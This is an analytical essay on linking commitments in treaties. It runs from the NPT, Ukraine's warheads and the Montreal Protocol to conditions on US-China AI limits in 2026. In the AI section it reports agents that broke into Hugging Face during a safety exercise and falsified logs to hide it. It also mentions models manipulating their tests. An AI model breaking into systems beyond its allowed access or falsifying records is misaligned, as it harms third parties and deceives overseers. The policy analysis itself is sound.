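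North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 2003. Most members benefit from their neighbours' renunciation of nuclear weapons whatever the nuclear powers do, so for them the ban was worth having by itself. Some have shown their dissatisfaction by refusing other commitments. Brazil and Egypt will not sign the Additional Protocol, a stricter inspection agreement, Brazil because the nuclear powers have not disarmed and Egypt because Israel remains outside the treaty. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

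### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads and 2,500 shorter-range tactical ones on its territory. It had declared in 1990 that it intended to be non-nuclear, and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 had made that aim popular. *The Trilateral Process*, by the former American ambassador Pifer (2011), lists four things the government wanted settled before it gave up the weapons: its security, payment for the uranium in the warheads, the cost of destroying missiles and silos, and the conditions for dismantling everything.

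Ukraine gave up the tactical warheads in the spring of 1992, before it had any agreement on payment. In May it signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made it a party to START I, the 1991 treaty cutting American and Soviet strategic weapons. The protocol also committed Ukraine to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state "in the shortest possible time".

Russia's parliament then attached its own condition to START I. It approved the treaty in November 1992 but would not let the government bring it into force until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had joined the NPT. A Russian deputy told the Los Angeles Times (1992) he believed the decision would help Ukraine "choose the right course". Belarus and Kazakhstan joined the NPT within sixteen months.

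Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, set opposite terms on 18 November 1993. In a resolution, it claimed the weapons as state property, rejected the Lisbon Protocol's article on the NPT, and offered to eliminate only 36% of the launchers and 42% of the warheads (Supreme Rada of Ukraine, 1993). By Pifer's count, that would have left Ukraine about 1,100 strategic warheads. The Rada also demanded security guarantees, foreign aid and compensation, including for the tactical weapons already removed, and it refused to exchange the START I ratification documents until other states met its conditions.

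*Letter dated 26 November 1993 from the Permanent Representative* (Vorontsov, 1993) contains Russia's reply, as sent to the UN. Russia argued that Ukraine's reservations were incompatible with Article 19 of the Vienna Convention because they undermined START I's objectives, and said it could no longer service the missiles in Ukraine without breaking the NPT. The Rada would consider joining the NPT only after START I took effect, while Russia's parliament would let START I take effect only after Ukraine had joined the NPT. Neither condition could be met unless one side gave way or both acted together.

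American mediators arranged for Ukraine and Russia to act together. In January 1994 the presidents of the three countries signed the Trilateral Statement, under which Ukraine would send warheads to Russia while Russia sent back fuel for Ukrainian power stations. In the first ten months Ukraine would transfer at least 200 warheads and Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced $60 million to Russia's atomic energy ministry, which was short of money, and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling. Ukraine shipped its first 60 warheads in March, about 3% of the strategic total, and began to receive fuel in April. If Russia had stopped delivering fuel, Ukraine could have kept its remaining warheads.

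The exchange ran with only minor delays until the last warheads left Ukraine on 31 May 1996. Pifer records only one serious late dispute, over debts that Russia had agreed to cancel as payment for the tactical weapons. Ukraine had handed those weapons over in advance, but it still had some strategic warheads when the dispute began that May, which probably helped it get the debts cancelled.

Ukraine's parliament dropped its earlier conditions and approved START I in February 1994. In November it voted 301 to 8 to join the NPT. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that $4 billion in promised Western aid was at stake, and that President Leonid Kuchma, who had once opposed the treaty, had told deputies that just maintaining the weapons safely would cost $10–30 billion. At a ceremony in Budapest on 5 December, Kuchma handed over Ukraine's accession to the NPT. At the same ceremony, the United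 States, Russia and Britain signed a memorandum of security assurances, and the parties brought START I into force.

In the Budapest Memorandum, the three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, not to use force or economic coercion against it, and to consult if anyone questioned whether they were keeping these promises. They had already made most of these promises to all European states or to all non-nuclear members of the NPT. American officials insisted on the word "assurance" because "guarantee" suggested a duty to defend Ukraine, and they rejected a Ukrainian proposal for a binding treaty. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Signs Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* reported that, according to diplomats, special treatment for Kyiv would have looked like giving in to nuclear blackmail.

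Russia seized Crimea in early 2014. When Ukraine invoked the Budapest Memorandum's consultation clause, the American and British foreign ministers met Ukraine's in Paris, but Russia's did not take part. President Putin suggested that a revolution in Kyiv had created a new state to which Russia owed nothing under the memorandum, an argument with little support outside Russia. The full-scale invasion of February 2022 made the Russian promise worthless. The United States and Britain responded with sanctions and large deliveries of weapons, which the memorandum did not require. In December 2024, on the memorandum's thirtieth anniversary, Ukraine's foreign ministry said it would accept no substitute for NATO membership.

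Ukraine still had reasons to give up the nuclear weapons. Launching the missiles took orders from both Moscow and Kyiv, Russia had removed the firing devices from warheads in storage, and many of the missiles were near the end of their working lives. Keeping them would also have isolated a poor new state from the West. Ukraine might have obtained stronger assurances by waiting, but the United States showed no sign of offering a treaty. Ukraine had given up the last of the weapons almost 18 years before Russia broke its promise, so it had nothing left to withhold in response.

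### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. It needed ratification by at least eleven countries accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption of these chemicals, and it met that threshold in time to take effect on 1 January 1989.

The drafters also used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members within a year, and later to stop exporting to them. They also planned to ban imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out therefore lost customers and suppliers, unlike the outsiders in the ten-state model.

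China and India stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, arguing that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage to the ozone layer and should pay for the remedy. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply but only general promises of help. China and India used just a few per cent of the world's CFCs, but other countries worried about their future use. If their 1.9 billion people had each consumed 0.3 kilograms a year, the protocol's limit for developing countries that qualified for the delay, they would have used about 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of world use in 1986.

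In London in June 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying, after the United States dropped its opposition. The fund had $160 million for its first three years and could receive up to $80 million more as other countries joined the protocol, a provision made mainly for China and India. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

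The London amendments also added the link to the treaty text, which states that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations will depend on the promised money and technology. A country that cannot comply because the help is inadequate can notify the secretariat, and the other members cannot start proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case. Donors renegotiate the fund every three years and agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

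Both sides have largely kept their commitments. Developing countries ended nearly all production and use of CFCs by the 2010 deadline. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China tightened enforcement and emissions fell, without any donor having to cut off funding.

The effects of the fund and the trade limits are difficult to separate. China and India refused to join when the trade limits were the main pressure and joined within two years of being offered money, so the fund explains their decisions better. The trade limits probably mattered more in countries such as South Korea, which exported electronics and vehicles and joined in 1992. The bargain was also unusually cheap, since chemical companies were already developing substitutes and the donors themselves would have suffered from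 a thinner ozone layer.

### START II and missile defence

Ukraine's accession to the NPT brought START I into force and opened the way for START II, which Presidents Bush and Yeltsin had signed in January 1993. START II would have cut each side to 3,000–3,500 strategic warheads. It would also have banned land-based missiles with several independently targeted warheads, which Pifer calls the most troubling for strategic stability. Such missiles give an enemy an incentive to strike first, because one of its warheads can destroy several on a single missile.

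Russia tied its acceptance of START II to the ABM Treaty, which barred both sides from building a nationwide missile defence. The US Senate approved START II in January 1996. The Russian parliament delayed until April 2000, partly in protest against the enlargement of NATO and American bombing in Iraq and Yugoslavia, and then approved it with two conditions. The United States had to ratify the 1997 agreements clarifying which defences the ABM Treaty allowed before START II could take effect, and Russia could withdraw from START II if the United States left the ABM Treaty.

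President Clinton never sent the 1997 agreements to the Senate, where they would probably have failed, so START II could not take effect. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the ABM Treaty. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer obliged to refrain from acts that would defeat START II's purpose.

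The United States was already keeping the commitment that Russia wanted, so Russia did not have to go first. The risk was that the United States would stop, and Russia could penalise it only by dropping START II. That threat did little to deter an administration that wanted missile defence and already planned to cut its arsenal below START II's limits. In May 2002 the two countries signed a simpler treaty that limited each to 1,700–2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012. The main loss was START II's ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The United States later cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each, but Russia kept and modernised its multiple-warhead ones.

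### What the statistics show

A second commitment can also give governments a reason to keep an agreement after they sign it, because a side that breaks the main promise loses the linked benefit too. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, tested this on military alliances that also contained trade provisions.

Poast looked at buffer states, which lie between two recent or current enemies, as Poland did between Germany and the Soviet Union. Allies have strong reasons to abandon such states, because defending them is dangerous and their neighbours often invade them. Poast reasoned that if a trade provision makes an ally more reliable there, it should do so almost anywhere. He compared buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions to those whose alliances had none and those without allies. The states with trade provisions avoided invasion and occupation more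 often and suffered fewer attacks by third parties, and their allies less often broke the terms for opportunistic reasons.

Poast had earlier tested whether offers of trade help states to reach agreement at all. He combined a database of treaties with failed talks that he found in diplomatic histories. His data cover 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945 that involved at least one European state, 181 of which produced an alliance. He then compared talks that included a trade offer with talks that did not, matching them on factors such as military strength and the number of states. Between 1860 and 1945 a trade offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points.

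Historians may have failed to record some offers made in talks that collapsed, which would make offers look more successful than they were. Allowing for this, Poast calculated that offers raised the probability of agreement by at most 23 percentage points. Between 1815 and 1859, before free-trade treaties became common in Europe, offers seemed to reduce the probability by 51 points, though this estimate is based on very few cases. Across the whole period, only 12 negotiations included a trade offer, and eight included an offer of aid.

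With so few offers, a handful of unusual negotiations could change the results. Governments that add trade to an alliance may also be the ones that already trust each other, and matching can correct only for measured differences. Poast gives more weight to other causes in a later book. According to a roundtable published by ISSF, an online forum on international security, he argues in the book that alliance talks tend to succeed when the parties' war plans are compatible, and tend to fail when the plans are incompatible and the parties have attractive alternatives.

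These results are even harder to apply to weapons bans. Allies can see when a partner fails to send troops, but a state that secretly builds a weapon may keep receiving the linked benefit. Most alliances have only a few members, so losing one partner's trade hurts, while each member of a 190-member treaty may leave punishment to the others. The trade provisions also brought yearly benefits that an injured partner could stop. The results therefore fit the Montreal fund much better than Article VI of the NPT. Studies outside security reach conclusions similar to Poast's. For example, *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) found that linking farm trade to other subjects helped overcome domestic resistance to opening markets, especially where an institution made the link credible.

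Linking can also weaken a pair of agreements. In the model in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, linking helps when issues are separable or can substitute for one another, and hurts when they are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is in place. As an example of substitutes, suppose two agreements guard against the same danger, and a state loses 2 if one ends but 7 if both end. The state can gain 3 by cheating on either. If the agreements are separate, it will cheat on one, for a net gain of 1, and keep the other. If a breach of one ends both, it will comply, because it would gain at most 6 by cheating and lose 7.

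Suppose two agreements are each useless without the other, so a state loses 5 whether one or both end. A state that could gain 4 by cheating on either would comply with each if it weighed them one at a time. If a breach of one formally ended both, it would do better to cheat on both, gaining 8 and losing only 5.

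## The conditions governments and companies attach to AI limits

The United States and China have no binding agreement that limits how capable AI systems may become, so it is too early to tell whether breaching one AI limit would end another. So far, governments and companies have stated their conditions for such limits in speeches, essays and voluntary commitments, most of which date from September to December 2026.

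| Who | Promise or position | Condition | Who judges | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, September | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | None stated | Each government | None apparent |
| United States and China, November | People involved in major military decisions that use AI | None stated | Each government | None apparent |
| Trump administration | Refuses to slow development | Wants to keep the American lead | Washington | Not applicable |
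| China | Keep AI under human control | None stated, but it objects to chip controls | Beijing | None apparent |
| Anthropic | Outside evaluators inside the company | None | The evaluators and the company | Voluntary |
| Anthropic | Slower gains in capability | Common rules for rivals, and China must not overtake | Nobody yet | Voluntary |
| OpenAI | Outside evaluators inside the company | None stated | The evaluators and the company | Voluntary |
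| Six US companies | Safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December | None stated | Auditors whom the companies hire | Voluntary |

The promises without conditions are about talking, testing and keeping people involved. Conditions about rivals appear as soon as someone proposes going slower.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September 2026 and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Washington they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

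The channel will be of little use until each country has made rules at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when one must notify the other.

Experts disagree about where that threshold is likely to be. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Earlier in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise, and falsified logs to hide it. The United States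 would have had to tell China about the break-in under Triolo's trigger, but probably not under Chan's, because it injured nobody and did little economic damage.

After the Shenzhen meeting, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes well beyond the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons. The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi had called on both countries to keep AI under human control.

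TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. An officer who approves a list of targets that software drew up a minute earlier may not be involved in the way the presidents meant.

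Bessent also said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. Xi apparently accepted the military promise anyway, as he had in Peru, when he accepted the sentence on nuclear weapons while earlier chip controls were in force. Beijing does not seem to make such promises conditional on access to chips, but it may do so for a limit that would slow its companies.

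### Beijing's complaint and Washington's lead

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay proposing that the industry slow the growth of AI capabilities. It also urged the US government to refuse China advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines, act against smugglers, and stop Chinese companies from remotely using such chips located in other countries. China's commerce ministry reacted angrily, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

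The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's AI development and keep China out of global AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. China Daily, another state newspaper, compared the proposed cooperation among American companies to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". It added that a global framework without China would not be quite global (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

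The complaint has some merit. Amodei wanted China to join a slowdown eventually, but he wanted the chip restrictions immediately. The restrictions would slow China, and the agreement would then slow it again, with no concession in return.

Still, neither newspaper seems to have named a change in chip policy that would bring China into a slowdown, so this was a grievance rather than conditional accession. China Daily welcomed the planned dialogue and argued that the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. At the White House, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and said he hoped Chinese companies would be treated fairly in the United States, as Financial Express reported in *US-China talks*. He did not make human control conditional on fair treatment. China likewise treated human control and no first use as two positions it holds at once,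 with neither conditional on the other.

Access to American chips may also be a weaker bargaining counter than it was. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own chip industry. He had reason to play down the effect of the controls, and weak demand for a second-tier chip does not show that China would turn down the best ones.

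Washington has been more explicit. On 14 September Trump dismissed the calls to slow down, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he was still resisting curbs ten days later, when Xi urged safeguards at the White House. In public, the administration has based its refusal on the US lead rather than the difficulty of verification, and it has proposed no limit that inspectors could check.

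A rival can accept inspections or a matching limit without ending up worse off, but it cannot accept a demand to stay behind on the same terms. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, and an agreement would slow both countries equally, keeping the gap at eight months. If Washington expects the gap to grow to twelve months without a deal, it sees the agreement as a loss of four months. If Beijing expects the gap to shrink to two, it sees a loss of six. Both would refuse, even though they cannot both be right. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, described a similar situation at a panel discussion covered by VOA, saying that the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations allowed.

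This could change if either government came to fear its own models. Neither gains from a lead in systems it cannot control, so that government would value a slowdown more and care less about the gap between them. Xi's remarks and Trump's consent to an incident channel suggest that both take the possibility of losing control seriously, but so far neither has given anything up because of it.

### Countries outside the contest

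If two countries build the most capable models, other governments may have little say in the rules. Kumari (2026) raises this worry in *AI slow down*, about both the technology and its governance. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, launched in September 2026 without the United States or China, is one attempt to gain a say. It can show what other countries want, but it cannot bind the frontier companies, which are nearly all American or Chinese.

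Developing countries have mostly asked for help building up their AI capacity rather than for restrictions. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on such help, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. The AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 also put less weight on restrictions than the first AI summit, held in Britain in 2023, which focused heavily on safety. According to MeriTalk, an American outlet that covers government technology, the New Delhi declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation.

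Nobody has yet offered these countries a limit to accept, so they have not had to make access a condition of accepting one. If somebody does, the Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent, since China and India joined after richer countries agreed to pay for substitutes. The NPT is a closer precedent because it offers members peaceful use of the same technology it restricts, and suppliers have to judge which uses are peaceful.

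Poorer countries would also have less to bargain with than China and India had in 1990, when other governments worried about China's and India's future use of CFCs. Few poorer countries could train a frontier model soon, though a country outside an agreement could still host a laboratory trying to avoid its limits.

### What the heads of AI companies promised

Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. This step gives outside evaluators, from organisations such as the testing non-profit METR, ongoing, employee-like access to the company. They can check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei also called on governments to require other companies to do the same.

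In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while paying attention to the problem of verifying compliance.

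An Anthropic co-founder's plan for slowing AI development also requires that China not overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In May Anthropic had already argued that democracies must lead in AI, and that their advantage in computing power made this possible. On this view, chip controls make a slowdown feasible because a country that is well ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety. But China has no reason to accept such controls so that the United States can be more cautious.

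In November Amodei repeated both positions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), supporting coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise does not depend on what rivals do, though Anthropic alone would decide whether the condition was met. He also outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors), and the general pace of development.

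Other company heads responded quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

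Musk's version would not cover the kind of incident that prompted the essay. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal exercise, so withholding a model from the public would not have stopped them.

Amodei expects unilateral steps to spread through what he calls a race to the top, in which employees and customers reward a company for good practice and its rivals copy it. OpenAI's prompt agreement to admit evaluators supports this, but evaluators do not slow a company down much, so the agreement is weak evidence that rivals would copy a real sacrifice. The Peru statement on nuclear launch also required little sacrifice.

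Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A critique published by Fudan University in Shanghai also examines the commercial and political interests behind Anthropic's earlier policy proposals. A rule can be good even if the company proposing it stands to benefit, but that interest is a good reason for someone else to decide how fast is too fast. Amodei partly concedes this by asking for legislation.

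### Safety rules that bend to a rival

Some companies have written conditions about competitors into their safety policies, which commit them to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

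The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a similar clause. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its share of the added risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a criminal can get the same help from a less careful company's model, one developer's safeguards prevent little harm, and the most careful company may lose customers and influence for little benefit. The argument is much weaker for dangers that come from the model itself, because a second uncontrolled system adds to the danger even if a careless rival built the first.

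These clauses resemble the reciprocity reservations to the Geneva Protocol, but they don't threaten the rule-breaker with harm. The reservations deterred gas attacks because a state that used gas risked being attacked with gas in return. An AI company that lowers its safeguards in response to a careless rival exposes the public to more risk without hurting the rival. It may even help the rival by making lax standards look normal.

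The exact wording also decides how far standards can fall. Suppose two companies have safeguards at level 10 and a third releases a comparable model with safeguards at level 4. Under a clause that lets each company match its least careful rival, the first two could drop to 4. A clause like OpenAI's, which requires the company to stay more protective than the rival, would stop them at about 5. If the third company later fell to 2, they could lower their safeguards again. Under either clause, each company judges for itself whether its rival's safeguards are comparable, usually without having seen them.

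### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In it, the companies say they believe each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said it would involve a good deal of self-policing.

The main objection to the accord is that it compels nobody to do anything and leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged. A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States makes this argument in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The word "will" appears in the accord only where the signatories promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. By contrast, the committee negotiates binding security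 agreements with private companies, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

The accord now has deadlines. On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Outsiders can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline. But the auditors will start a month before the minimum standards are due, and the companies they audit will pay them.

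The six companies signed together, so none had to go first, and none made its signature depend on China. But the accord does not limit development, so it has not tested whether they would accept a limit that Chinese companies did not face. It also has no penalties, so a company that fell behind on its audits would lose only some reputation.

### A treaty with a trigger

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose what they call a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Its central institutions would be AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. The treaty would work as follows:

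1. The institutes set a threshold of training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model, and revise it over time.
2. Cloud companies check who their customers are and report how much compute they use, which helps regulators find developers above the threshold.
3. The institutes, or other public bodies, test each model above the threshold while it is still in development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors can examine the developer's security and management.
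4. The institutes judge whether the model poses an unacceptable risk, whether through loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. They may require the developer to present a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level.
5. If they find the risk unacceptable, the member states must make sure that development pauses.

Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, a pause would depend on a finding about a model, not on what another state has promised, so no government could postpone one by citing a rival's position. Governments might still decline to join, and Scholefield and colleagues accept that the treaty would have to include both the United States and China to be effective. Ideally, they would apply it to military models too.

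Under the proposal, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model is not unacceptably dangerous, but the duty to pause begins when they determine that it is. Many models would probably meet neither condition, because testers using today's methods can often neither establish the danger nor rule it out. Britain's institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 models above the threshold are dangerous, and that the tests flag 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. The institutes would pause about 14 models, only four of them dangerous, and let one dangerous model through. Developers would complain about the roughly ten needless pauses. If the institutes demanded more proof before acting, they would miss more of the dangerous models.

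The strongest objection is that each government might have to trust the findings of its rival's institute, because secrecy may limit an institute to examining models from its own country. A Chinese official, for example, would have to believe an American institute's report that the newest American model was safe, without seeing the evidence. This is another instance of the transparency–security trade-off. China also had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

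Scholefield and colleagues thought the public might support a treaty only after concrete harm, so they recommended incident reporting as an early step. The incidents of 2026 partly support this view. They led to a communication channel and a voluntary accord, which go beyond what existed a year earlier but fall far short of a treaty.

### Warning signs agreed in advance

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two governments agree now on which signs of danger would make both of them slow down or pause particular kinds of AI work later. Wagman doubts that they could negotiate a permanent speed limit or agree about privacy, censorship or military use, but thinks they could reach this narrower pact because neither benefits from losing control of AI.

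Her possible warning signs include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, and sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber capabilities. She also suggests watching for development practices that make it harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing, and for unusual increases in computing use. The brakes would apply before a model reached a dangerous capability.

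An agreement to stop if a warning sign appears is attractive because neither side gives up anything when it signs. Each side also decides before it knows which country will reach the warning sign first, which makes it easier to be fair. The agreement becomes harder to keep once a sign appears, because one country then knows that it is ahead and has the most to lose by stopping.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and the penalties heavy enough, to deter it. The chance of detection needed depends on what a state could gain by cheating. If a state gains 10 from secret work and loses 30 if caught, it will comply once the chance of detection exceeds 25%. If secret work might bring a decisive lead worth 100, the chance has to exceed about 77%. The second case applies to a state that believes AI will decide its place in the world,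 and Trump's remark about winning suggests that he believes this.

The most important signs are the hardest to see from abroad. Satellites and trade records can reveal new data centres and large chip purchases. The share of research that AI does by itself, or a model's attempts to manipulate its tests, would be visible only inside the company. Wagman thinks embedded evaluators could help, but says they solve the problem within a laboratory, not between rival states.

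The two governments would also find it hard to agree on a threshold for each warning sign. Amodei believes that AI's growing ability to build its successors has been speeding up progress since the summer of 2026. If the governments set the threshold at today's level, the pact would restrict both countries immediately, which Washington has refused. If they set it much higher, the limits might take effect too late for the extra time to be useful.

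### Threatening to slow China

A different approach is to make refusal more damaging to the country that refuses. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They say the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI development, and give up the threat in return for a slowdown that binds both countries.

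Suppose that racing freely is worth 4 to China, because it hopes to catch up, and that a mutual slowdown is worth 3. Racing while the United States throttles it is worth 1, and a slowdown that locks it into second place is worth 0. China would race freely if it could. Under a believable threat of throttling, it would accept the mutual slowdown as a fair deal, since 3 is better than 1, but it would still refuse the unfair deal that locks it into second place, since 0 is worse than 1.

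The threat fails if China can build enough good chips of its own to make a throttled race worth more than 3. It also fails if China expects Washington to keep throttling after a deal, because the deal would then be worth less than it appears. The second problem looks more serious now. The United States already restricts chip sales for reasons unrelated to a slowdown, and it tightened the restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Even Amodei, who wants coordination with China, wants to keep them. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that signing a deal would ease the restrictions.

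An explicit threat would also seem to confirm the Global Times's claim that safety is a cover for containment. Washington could make a better impression by presenting the same trade as an offer to relax existing controls step by step as China carried out verified limits. Russia gave Ukraine reactor fuel in return for warheads in much this way. But chips are harder to exchange in instalments, because China could keep the ones it had received if the deal broke down, whereas Ukraine's fuel was useful mainly for its power stations. Relaxing the controls would also reduce the lead that Trump wants to protect.

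### Starting with the countries that control chips

Several of these proposals assume that restraint is pointless unless everyone joins. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud computing need not wait for every state to join.

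The argument is that countries with no frontier AI company of their own, such as the Netherlands, have leverage over those that do because so few companies supply the industry. American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. Only ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines that print the smallest circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the memory that the chips need.

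Coalition members would halt dangerous development at home, gather their chips in monitored data centres, and refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. They would offer states that joined access to the coalition's computers and help with the cost of monitoring. States that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and possibly sanctions. If an outsider moved toward superintelligence anyway, members would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

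This design avoids the weakness of the test ban treaty, under which any of 44 states could delay the whole agreement. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, it also makes staying out expensive. MIRI acknowledges that companies could still move forbidden research abroad, researchers could emigrate, and foreign firms with lower safety costs could undercut firms in member states. Members would also have to pay to monitor every outsider, which would be most expensive at the start, when few members would share the bill.

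Better methods could gradually weaken the coalition's control. If the number of chips needed to build a dangerous model halved every year, a project that takes 64,000 chips today would take 1,000 in six years. MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage, and wants members to be able to lower the limits quickly.

The greater objection is that the coalition can do without small states but not without the United States and China, which have both refused to slow down. MIRI itself treats both as necessary members. If China stayed out, the coalition would be cutting off a country that is already trying to reproduce every step of the supply chain, and its last resort would be to attack the data centres of a nuclear power. MIRI's own example of North Korea weakens its case, because North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions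 from most of the world and has far fewer resources than China.

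## Whether to tie compute limits, evaluations and safety testing together

MIRI's coalition would restrict chips, training and research together. Few other AI proposals rely on a single limit, and most combine three obligations. A compute cap limits the number of operations a developer may use to train a model. An evaluation duty requires someone to measure what a model can do, including anything dangerous, and report the result. A safety testing obligation also bars a developer from training a model further or releasing it if it misses a set standard.

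| Obligation | What it restrains | How others can check it | How it fails alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | The size of training runs | Counting chips and watching how their owners use them | Better methods get more out of the same operations |
| Evaluation | Nothing directly | Repeating the tests or watching them | The model recognises the test, or nobody acts on the result |
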